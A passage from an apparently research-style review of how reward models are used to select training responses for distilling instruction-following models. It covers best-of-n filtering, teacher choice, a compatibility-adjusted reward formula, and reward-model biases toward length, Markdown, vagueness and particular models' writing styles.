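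Dropping the length step doesn't isolate the effect of the reward score either, because Filter 5 still requires a prompt that a Llama model rated "good" or better in quality and at least "easy" in difficulty. Since the reward cutoff of −12 is so lenient, these conditions probably account for most of the filtering.

Filters 2 and 4 differ only in how they use the reward model. Filter 2 applies the −12 cutoff, and Filter 4 applies the reward difference. Filter 2's student scored about one point higher than Filter 4's on all three measures in the table. When the opponent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Filter 4's student scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than Filter 2's. Xu and colleagues give standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.5 points for the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, so neither rule is clearly better.

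### Changing the scorer, the teacher or the prompts

Yin and colleagues compared two reward models using the PiKa dataset. They applied best-of-n selection to GPT-4o's responses to 10,000 expert-level prompts, once with a Skywork-V2 model and once with ArmoRM, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each resulting dataset. The length-controlled win rate was 31.01% with Skywork and 29.85% with ArmoRM, and the ordinary win rates were closer, at 30.32% and 30.05%.

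Yin and colleagues also trained on three random samples of 10,000 PiKa examples, which gave length-controlled rates of 31.01, 30.09 and 30.45. The Skywork result in the comparison is the highest of these three, and the ArmoRM result is 0.24 below the lowest, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either scorer. The two reward models may have selected many of the same responses.

Other changes to the PiKa recipe had far larger effects:

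| Change to the 10,000-example recipe | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.01 |
| ArmoRM instead of Skywork-V2 | 29.85 |
| Prompts rewritten to be easier | 24.36 |
| Prompts rewritten to be easier again | 21.86 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o as teacher | 14.59 |

Changing the teacher lowered student scores by 16.4 points, about 14 times as much as changing the reward model. Simplifying the prompts lowered scores by 6.7 points, and simplifying them further lowered scores by another 2.5, but the teacher had to answer the new prompts, so the responses changed too. A scorer can only choose from what the teacher wrote, and responses from two teachers can differ far more than two responses from the same teacher.

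Selecting by score also did not make Magpie-Pro, an easier dataset, as good as PiKa. Fine-tuning on the 30,000 Magpie-Pro conversations that Skywork-V2 scored highest gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.86, compared with 32.82 for 30,000 PiKa examples. The 300,000 conversations from Magpie-Pro's standard filter gave 24.06 in the same evaluation.

### Ranking teachers by their average reward

Developers can also use a reward model to choose the teacher. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models as teachers, with five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters as students. In the main comparison, 19 open models answered the same 100,000 prompts, which gave each student 19 training sets. (GPT-4, the twentieth teacher, was in a separate comparison on other prompts.) Xu and colleagues then ranked the teachers by their students' performance and checked which measurements of the training data, made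 before any fine-tuning, predicted that ranking.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means complete agreement. The averages over the five students were:

| Measurement of the training data | Average rank correlation with student performance |
|---|---|
| Compatibility-Adjusted Reward | 0.89 |
| Average reward, Skywork 27B | 0.87 |
| Instruction-following difficulty, measured with the student | 0.84 |
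| Average reward, Skywork 8B | 0.80 |
| Average response length | 0.59 |
| Average reward, ArmoRM | 0.57 |
| Perplexity, measured with the student | 0.43 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Instruction-following difficulty is the perplexity of a response given its prompt divided by its perplexity without the prompt, so it is high when the prompt does little to help the model predict the response. This metric needs no reward model, but it predicted the ranking better than the 8B Skywork model did.

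ArmoRM did slightly worse than simply counting tokens, possibly because it corrects for verbosity. Arena-Hard's win rate doesn't adjust for length, so scores that do may correlate with it less. In that case, a low correlation would partly reflect the benchmark's bias toward longer answers, and wouldn't show that ArmoRM is bad at recognising quality.

A high correlation in this table doesn't show that a reward model is good at best-of-n selection. Averaging scores over 100,000 responses cancels out most of the random error and leaves broad differences between models such as Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Best-of-n selection compares five responses by the same model to a single prompt, where the differences are smaller and nothing averages out the error. Conversely, a scorer might rank teachers badly because it favours one model's style, but still order that model's own responses well.

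### The larger-models paradox

Average reward rose with model size in every family except Phi-3, but a larger and generally better model was sometimes a worse teacher than a smaller one from the same family. Xu and colleagues call this the larger-models paradox. Qwen2-7B was a better teacher than Qwen2-72B for all five students, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on the average of the two benchmarks. Gemma-2-9b-it was better than the 27B version for four of the five.

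Some of the other examples are less convincing. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405B model for four students, but by at most 0.7 points, and the larger model was ahead by about as much for the fifth. These gaps are close to the noise between runs. Large teachers can also do well. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall, even though the 7B model from that family beat the 32B one. With a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, the 70B Llama teacher still beat the 405B one (17.9 to 16.3), but Gemma-2-27b-it was now slightly ahead of the 9B Gemma model.

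Xu and colleagues attribute the paradox to compatibility between teacher and student. They compare it to giving a primary school pupil a good college textbook. Students did relatively well with teachers from their own model family, which fits this explanation. The Gemma-2-2B base model learned best from its own instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-2b-it, ahead of every larger teacher.

### Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

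To include compatibility in the prediction, Xu and colleagues divide the average reward by a term that grows with the student's loss:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(D,\theta)=\frac{r(D)}{1+\beta\,L(D,\theta)}.$$

Here $r(D)$ is the average reward of the responses in dataset $D$, and $L(D,\theta)$ is the loss of the student's base model on those responses before fine-tuning. A high loss means the responses are unlike what the student would write. The constant $\beta$ determines how much the loss counts. Xu and colleagues set it to 3 and took the rewards from the 27B Skywork model.

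Suppose a large teacher's responses have an average reward of 20 and a loss of 1.0, and a smaller teacher's have an average reward of 18 and a loss of 0.8.

| | Average reward | Loss | CAR | CAR with 10 subtracted from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 20 | 1.0 | 20 / 4.0 = 5.00 | 10 / 4.0 = 2.50 |
| Small teacher | 18 | 0.8 | 18 / 3.4 = 5.29 | 8 / 3.4 = 2.35 |

The smaller teacher has the higher CAR, which is how the formula can account for the paradox. But a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no natural zero. Subtracting 10 from all of them gives an equally valid reward model, yet it reverses the ranking here, as the last column shows. If the average rewards were negative, a higher loss would even raise the CAR. The formula is therefore reliable only when the reward model's zero point happens to suit it, or after a deliberate choice of zero.

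Xu and colleagues conclude that existing measures, including reward scores, are inadequate for predicting which teacher will work best, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Unadjusted scores from the 27B Skywork model reached a rank correlation of 0.87, and CAR added less than 0.02. With 19 teachers, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.7 to 0.95, although two measures tested on the same teachers can be compared more precisely than that suggests. About 70% of CAR's total improvement came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B. The correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for that student and fell slightly for Llama-3.2-3B.

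With the weaker 8B Skywork model as the scorer, CAR had a lower average correlation than the reward model alone (0.798 versus 0.804), although Xu and colleagues write that CAR still outperforms it. CAR did better for three students, tied for one and did worse for Qwen2-1.5B. Choosing a better reward model raised the correlation far more than adjusting for compatibility did, with correlations ranging from 0.57 to 0.87 across the three scorers.

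The criticism of reward scores is stronger for comparisons within a model family. A scorer can rank most of 19 models correctly and still wrongly place Qwen2-72B above Qwen2-7B, when a developer may be choosing between those two.

### Picking the best response from many teachers

In a further experiment on the same collection of responses, the reward model picked a response to each prompt from all the teachers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, used eight sets of 1,000 prompts, selected in different ways, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on one response to each prompt. The response was either the highest-scoring of the 19, a random one, or a random one from the top five. They tested the students on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10.

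Students trained on the highest-scoring responses beat those trained on random ones for seven of the eight sets of prompts, and averaged 4.79 across all eight, compared with 4.60. Li and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring response is the best choice and use it in the rest of their work. But students trained on a random pick from the top five averaged 4.80 and did better than those trained on the highest-scoring response for half of the sets. As with the five Gemma responses, most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding lower-ranked responses.

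The benefit also depended on the prompts. Li and colleagues define a prompt's "stability" as how closely its reward scores follow model size within each family. Choosing the highest-scoring response instead of a random one raised the MT-Bench score by 0.51 on the most stable prompts and by 0.18 on the least stable. If model size is a fair guide to response quality, the reward score helped the student more on prompts where independent evidence supported the score. The larger-models paradox complicates this reading, because students don't always learn more from better responses.

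Training on responses from all 19 teachers also worked better than using only one. Li and colleagues trained four students on prompts selected in three ways, with responses either from the whole group or from a single large model. Students trained on the whole group's responses scored higher on Arena-Hard in 11 of 12 comparisons with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in all 12 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, by averages of 3.3 and 4.2 points. These gaps are larger than the gain from best-of-five within one teacher, as expected when the candidates differ more. Part of the gain may come from variety, since a student trained on 19 models' responses is exposed to more ways of answering. Measuring that part would require Arena-Hard results for students trained on responses from randomly chosen teachers.

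Prompt filters offer only indirect evidence about the choice of response. Yu and colleagues report that their RIP prompt filter improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by 9.4% over training on unfiltered prompts, but they trained the students with DPO rather than SFT.

### Correct responses that taught less

Even a perfectly reliable check on correctness doesn't determine which responses a student should learn from. Tiwari and colleagues studied this with teachers they had trained by reinforcement learning on maths and coding. During training, the teacher wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a verifier marked each one right or wrong. Developers usually throw these responses away and later have the finished teacher write new ones. Tiwari and colleagues tried to reuse the old ones, which would have avoided generating about 58 million tokens in maths and 18 million in coding.

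Tiwari and colleagues' simplest method was to choose a random correct response for each prompt from all stages of the teacher's training. Students trained on these responses did worse than students trained on correct responses from the finished teacher in all ten maths settings and seven of eight coding comparisons. On average, they scored 1.95 points lower in maths and 4.44 points lower in coding. Every response in both datasets had passed the verifier, but Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the older ones come from versions of the teacher that could already solve a problem but hadn't yet learned the more useful ways of reasoning.

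The comparison somewhat favours the finished teacher. In maths, its dataset included every correct response out of eight per prompt, while the reused data had only one per prompt. Tiwari and colleagues also tried several learning rates for the finished teacher's data and kept the best result, but used a single setting for the reused data. In coding, both datasets had one response per prompt and the deficit was larger, so the number of responses can't be the whole explanation.

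A second experiment kept the prompts fixed and changed only which correct response the student learned from. Instead of picking at random, Tiwari and colleagues took the response with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher that wrote it:

$$\bar\ell(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\pi_T$ is the teacher at the stage when it generated the response. This rule improved SFT by about 1.5 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. GRAPE, which picks the response to which the student assigns the highest probability, added another 1.05 points with one maths teacher model and 1.23 with the other. In coding, the two rules did about equally well.

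The teacher's probabilities can stand in for the student's because the two models tend to assign high probabilities to the same responses. Agreement was highest for students from the teacher's family, Qwen3, and lowest for Gemma-2-2B. The teacher's probabilities also require no extra computation, since the training run has already recorded them, whereas GRAPE has to run every correct response through each new student.

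GRAPE and CAR both use the student's probabilities, but GRAPE works on single responses and CAR on whole datasets. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, using these probabilities clearly improved the choice between correct responses. A reward model doesn't use them, so it gives a response the same score whether the student has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion, and best-of-n selection picks the same training set for every student.

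Incorrect responses were useful too. Tiwari and colleagues' full method starts with SFT on prompts that the teacher always solved, then applies DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the other prompts. On average, students trained this way scored within 0.4 points of those trained on the finished teacher's data in maths and 0.9 points higher in coding. DPO alone failed for some students. Gemma-2-2B solved 4.3% of MATH500 after DPO alone and 17.1% when SFT came first.

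All these students had 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, and Tiwari and colleagues trained each one only once. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test problems, so they don't cover the variation between training runs. The likelihood rules also chose between responses that had already passed a test. Without a test, the most likely response could be a common mistake.

### When the judge and the filter share tastes

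Tiwari and colleagues tested their student models on producing correct answers or working code. The comparisons involving reward-selected responses used language-model judges instead. The judges' ratings of a student's answers measure something close to what a reward model predicts about the training data. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to a certain tone, filtering will put more of that tone into the data, the student will learn it, and the student's ratings will rise even if its answers are no more accurate.

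GPT-4 supplied many of ArmoRM's training ratings, which links ArmoRM directly to the usual judges. The first Skywork models probably picked up some of the same preferences from the pairs that ArmoRM labelled. The length-controlled win rate corrects for only one of these shared preferences, the one for longer answers.

When Xu and colleagues trained Minitron on GPT-4's responses, it averaged 5.7, compared with 14.9 when they trained it on responses from the much smaller Gemma-2-9b-it. They suspect that GPT-4's responses were shorter and that the judge scored them lower as a result. If so, a teacher's success on these benchmarks depends partly on style, in this case on writing at the length the judge scores higher.

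Using several judges is a partial check. Yin and colleagues had three models judge the same students on AlpacaEval 2, with these length-controlled win rates:

| Judge | PiKa student | Magpie-Pro student | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 24.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.0 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 9.5 | 16.0 |

With the length adjustment, the three judges rank the students in the same order, but their scores vary widely, so results from papers that use different judges aren't comparable. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini put the Magpie-Pro student slightly ahead of PiKa's, 28.5 to 27.6, but the Magpie-Pro student's answers were about 28% longer. All three judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-4o, which wrote PiKa's training responses, so their agreement may reflect a preference that OpenAI's models share.

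Comparing a judge with people is more informative, provided the test is strict enough. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as their judge and found that its ratings were within one step of human ratings about 80% of the time. Two raters choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time on Arena-Hard's five-step scale and 28% on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The test also can't detect a bias that people share with the judge, such as trusting a confident answer.

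Questions with known answers can put the same datasets in a different order. OpenHermes 2.5 is a public collection of a million conversations. Llama-3-8B trained on it did poorly in Yin and colleagues' judged comparison but solved far more school maths problems:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 12.4 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
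| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 24.1 | 47.9 | 64.3 |
| PiKa | 32.8 | 52.8 | 62.9 |

The datasets differ in much more than filtering, so the table doesn't show that filtering with reward models causes weak performance in maths. Magpie's weakness in maths didn't show up in its AlpacaEval 2 results. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the small share of reasoning problems in the data, and the GSM8K score rose from 47.9 to 63.1 after they added 150,000 maths, coding and reasoning examples.

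## Tests of reward models: length, formatting and writing style

Researchers can find out which property of a student's training responses the reward model favoured by testing the reward model alone, changing the form of a response while keeping its content as constant as possible. The student's results don't show this.

### From rewarding length to penalising it

The first reward models tended to score longer responses higher. Lamparth and colleagues trace this to the preference data, citing the finding in Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. They also cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which reinforcement learning turned a slight skew of this kind into a large one.

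Developers have since tried to remove the effect of length with corrections such as ArmoRM's verbosity penalty, or by selecting training pairs more carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length still matters. They used GSM8K's school maths problems because a solution can become much longer or shorter without its answer changing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the team sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

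Each reward model scored all three. If length had no effect, the concise and verbose correct solutions would beat the incorrect one equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
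| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model performs at chance when the solutions are of similar length, so little of its 83.7% comes from recognising correct maths. It would probably have scored a long wrong solution just as highly, but the test doesn't include one.

The four newer models have the opposite bias. Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model scores the wrong solution above a concise correct one 15% of the time and above a verbose correct one 29% of the time. A filter that uses this model can therefore discard a correct long solution and keep a wrong short one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for wordiness.

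Part of the penalty may be for the rewriting rather than the length. Fein and colleagues checked the original answers but describe no second check on the rewrites, and an 8B model trying to triple a solution's length may add mistakes as well as padding. Padding alone is a poor reason to prefer a wrong solution, which is the comparison here, though a reader might reasonably prefer the concise solution to the padded one.

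### Length inside a best-of-n filter

One teacher's responses to the same prompt usually differ much less in length than these rewrites do. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of length in their PiKa pipeline, where the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model chose among five GPT-4o responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Length and score had a correlation of 0.31 over the whole pool. The model chose the longest response 30.8% of the time, and the chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones.

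Yin and colleagues call the correlation mild and conclude that length is not the dominant factor. That is fair, but the filter chose the longest of the five responses 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it ignored length. With 5,000 prompts, the difference is far too large to be sampling error. If scores and lengths are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, a rate of 30.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The chosen responses are only slightly longer because GPT-4o's five responses to each prompt were similar in length.

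The correlation of 0.31 is harder to interpret because it mixes two possible effects. Some prompts may get both longer responses and higher scores, and longer responses to the same prompt may also score higher. Only the second effect influences best-of-n selection, while both influence a threshold filter.

Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts with the same five reward models. Averaged over the models, the absolute correlation between length and score was 0.32 across all responses but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. For the Skywork model that PiKa used, the correlation within a prompt was 0.13 on AlpacaEval and 0.02 on GSM8K. So the pooled correlation can greatly overstate the effect of length on best-of-n selection, although PiKa's 30.8% suggests that it doesn't in that pipeline.

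This same Skywork model scored padded maths solutions lower, so it does not consistently reward or penalise length. The effect of length seems to depend on what the extra words contain. The padding in the maths test added nothing to the answer, whereas GPT-4o's longer responses to expert questions may well have covered more.

### When a longer response is a better one

One PiKa prompt asks for an analysis of non-lethal methods of whale research, a comparison with lethal methods, examples of successful studies, an examination of Japan's whaling, and an explanation of how international cooperation could help. A response that skips one of these is shorter and worse. A reward model that scored responses only on quality would still give longer responses higher scores on prompts like this, so a correlation between length and score does not prove length bias.

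This explanation requires a fairly strong link between length and quality. If PiKa's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and reflect length only through quality, then length and quality would need a correlation of 0.56 to produce the 0.28 correlation between length and score. That is possible for prompts with many parts, but nobody has measured it for PiKa. Testing it would require rating the responses for completeness and accuracy, then checking whether length still predicts the score among responses with equal ratings.

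Treating all length as bias can make a reward model worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) that tested two ways to weaken the link between length and reward: balancing the training data and giving length a separate output. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

A preference for length can also have little effect on accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits a logistic regression to reward models' choices between pairs of candidates:

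$$\operatorname{logit} P = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the outcome under study and $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in tokens. The intercept $\beta_0$ gives the result for candidates of equal length. On a set of pairs about utilitarianism, every model favoured the longer candidate, with $\beta_1$ between 0.07 and 0.14. At 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens multiply the odds by about 2.7. Even so, accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the unadjusted figure. That can happen when the longer candidate is wrong about as often as it is right. In a distillation pool where the longer responses were usually the wrong ones, the same preference would do much more harm.

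### Bold text, exclamation marks and Markdown

Formatting usually changes along with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two responses to a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", puts key phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll in two plain sentences. FsfairX, the model on which ArmoRM was built, scored the false response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the false response only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but best-of-2 selection would still keep it.

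Shinoda and colleagues also split RewardBench's pairs by whether the better response had more or less of a given feature. FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% when the better response had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer. For bold text, they were 94.0% when it had more and 66.7% when it had less. Every model in the comparison scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs where the better response had less bold text, which suggests that there were very few such pairs.

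The responses in these pairs differ in many ways besides layout, so the split can miss or exaggerate a bias. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, was almost equally accurate whether the better response was longer or shorter (89.9% and 89.3%). On RM-Bench, which varies style deliberately, the same model was right 86.7% of the time when style favoured the correct response and 45.7% when it favoured the wrong one.

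Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct responses, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o until they had a correct and an incorrect solution. Each safety pair contains a refusal and either a helpful or a harmful answer. Each response appears in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text.

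Three styles for each response give nine comparisons per prompt:

- Easy accuracy averages the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy averages the three in which the styles match.
- Hard accuracy averages the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The table combines results from Liu, Yao and colleagues with later ones from Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork.

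| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B, first release | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B, v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
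| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

ArmoRM and FsfairX are equally accurate when the styles match, but style affects ArmoRM's choices much less, possibly because of its verbosity correction. The two rows come from different papers, though, and published scores for the same model vary. Shinoda and colleagues report scores for FsfairX of 88.4 on Easy and 49.8 on Hard, a gap of 38.6 points, which is still much larger than ArmoRM's.

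The first Skywork model's overall Hard score of 46.6% overstates its accuracy on most tasks. It scored 34% in chat, 28% in maths and 31% in code, so in those three areas it usually preferred the wrong response when that response was more elaborate. Its safety accuracy must have been about 93% to produce the overall average. A refusal is easy to distinguish from harmful instructions in any style, whereas a correct proof and a wrong one may differ by only a few symbols.

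The V2 models are far better on Hard, but they still score higher on Easy than on Hard, which seems to conflict with their penalty on verbose maths solutions. A likely explanation is that the short responses in RM-Bench are summaries, averaging 40 tokens in chat compared with 351 for the correct detailed version, so the longer response contains more information. Removing the Markdown also changed more than the format. Liu, Yao and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave the content alone, but the correct safety responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172. RM-Bench therefore measures how often elaborate presentation outweighs an error, but it can't fully separate the effect of layout from that of level of detail.

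Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of language models trained against them by reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). This is weak evidence because it covers only four reward models, and it may not apply to student models trained on filtered data.

### Comparing reward models with readers

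People also like some kinds of formatting, so a filter that selects for those isn't necessarily at fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same pairs of responses to reward models and to people, testing five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to add more of it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, cancels out changes that any rewriting would cause.

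Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models, all trained on Skywork's v0.2 preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Random guessing would disagree in about 50%.

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, but it was the least troubling because people mostly liked lists too. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only 12.6% of those pairs. They scored the wordier version higher just 60.1% of the time. Jargon and vagueness were bigger problems, with more than 50% disagreement on each. A filter that keeps vague responses gives the student model less to learn from. For example, a vague response to a question about the benefits of exercise might mention weight, general health and well-being, while a specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat,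 which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

Three commercial chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges also favoured vague responses more than people did. A benchmark that relies on such a judge might not penalise a student model for learning to give vague responses.

Zhang and colleagues' *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that many preference models favor lists, emojis and other markers, and that training can easily amplify these preferences. To see where their models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

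The increase from 65.5% to 89.5% does not by itself show that training amplified the tendency to favor lists. A reward model that had learned exactly the 65.5% figure, and detected no other difference between two responses, would always score the list higher, so best-of-n selection would always keep it.

On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so they influenced the models more strongly than people, and in the opposite direction. This evidence links the training data to the models' preferences but doesn't prove that one caused the other. For jargon, the imbalance of 54.4% seems too small to explain the result on its own. ArmoRM's scores decided most of the training labels, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as human choices, so some of the imbalance may come from ArmoRM rather than from people.

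Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-turn questions in English, and the GSM8K and RM-Bench prompts are also in English, so these results provide little evidence of how a reward model scores a correct answer in another language or in a regional dialect. The rewriting method would be a good way to test this. A researcher could translate a response or put it into dialect, translate it back, and compare the two scores.

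### Resemblance to a particular model's writing

Language models differ in their habits of phrasing, and reward models learn from text that a few model families wrote. Fein and colleagues tested whether scores depend on how much a response resembles the writing of a given model $m$. They measured resemblance by the log-probability that $m$ assigns to the response, divided by its length in bytes:

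$$s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

A bland, predictable response gets a high value from every model. To isolate what is specific to $m$, they subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x).$$

Model-style sensitivity is the Spearman correlation between this quantity and the reward. A positive value means that responses score higher when $m$ finds them more predictable than the other models do. Fein and colleagues calculated it from 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. These are the results for half of the panel:

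| Resemblance to | Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | AllenAI, Llama-3.1 8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

For every reward model, the mean absolute correlation across the ten language models is close to 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Each reward model also has stronger correlations with some language models, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value, which correspond to 4–16% of the variation. The largest is 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

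The Qwen3-based Skywork model has a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B, its base, and 0.17 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that a reward model favours the style of its base model.

These correlations also don't control for content, which the rewriting experiments try to do. If responses that resemble Llama-2's writing are often worse, an accurate reward model should score them lower. Quality can't easily explain all of the correlations, though, because reward models disagree about the same style. Responses that resemble Gemma-2-9b-it's writing tend to get slightly higher scores from Skywork's Llama model and lower scores from AllenAI's, although both are strong reward models.

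This sensitivity to style has little effect when all the candidates come from one teacher, because they share most of its habits. It matters more when the candidates come from several teachers, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where a reward model chose among responses from 19 models. Suppose that, among the responses to each prompt, the reward score has a correlation of 0.25 with similarity to one model's style. Under the normal model, choosing the best of 19 then moves the average kept response 0.46 standard deviations towards that style. The teacher whose style is closest would be chosen more often than the quality of its answers justifies, and the students would learn its phrasing along with its content.

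A teacher whose responses often score highest may be better than the others, or its responses may score higher because of their style. To separate the two, a developer could have one model rewrite all the teachers' responses in the same style, check that the content is unchanged, and score them again. If a teacher's lead disappears, it came mostly from style.

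## Tests of reward models: correctness, confidence and agreement with the user

A response with a sensible length and a plain layout can still be wrong. Researchers test whether a reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones by giving it responses whose correctness they already know and counting how often a correct one scores highest.

### Four benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark on which Skywork compared its loss functions, has 2,985 pairs of responses in chat, reasoning and safety. Random guessing scores 50%, and by late 2024 the best models scored about 95%.

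*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with only small differences among the right ones. If it always scored "red" highest, best-of-n selection would give the student only "red" as an answer.

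Some of the wrong responses in RewardBench 2 are artificial, because the model had a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used only errors that models made without being instructed to. The correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), takes questions from existing tests of general knowledge, maths, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. Four chat models each wrote 32 responses to each question, and a program checked them. The team dropped nearly all questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They then drew five pairs per question, each with a right and a wrong response from the same model, which is close to the choice a best-of-n filter has to make.

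In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to harder questions. They sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't solve a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on code.

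PPE's correctness part and JudgeBench rely on questions with checkable answers, for which a developer could use a verifier instead of a reward model. Neither covers essays or personal advice, where a reward model is most useful. The factual items in RewardBench 2 include open-ended questions, but their labels come from two language models that had to agree.

### How ArmoRM and the Skywork models score

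Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared their own and other reward models on all four benchmarks:
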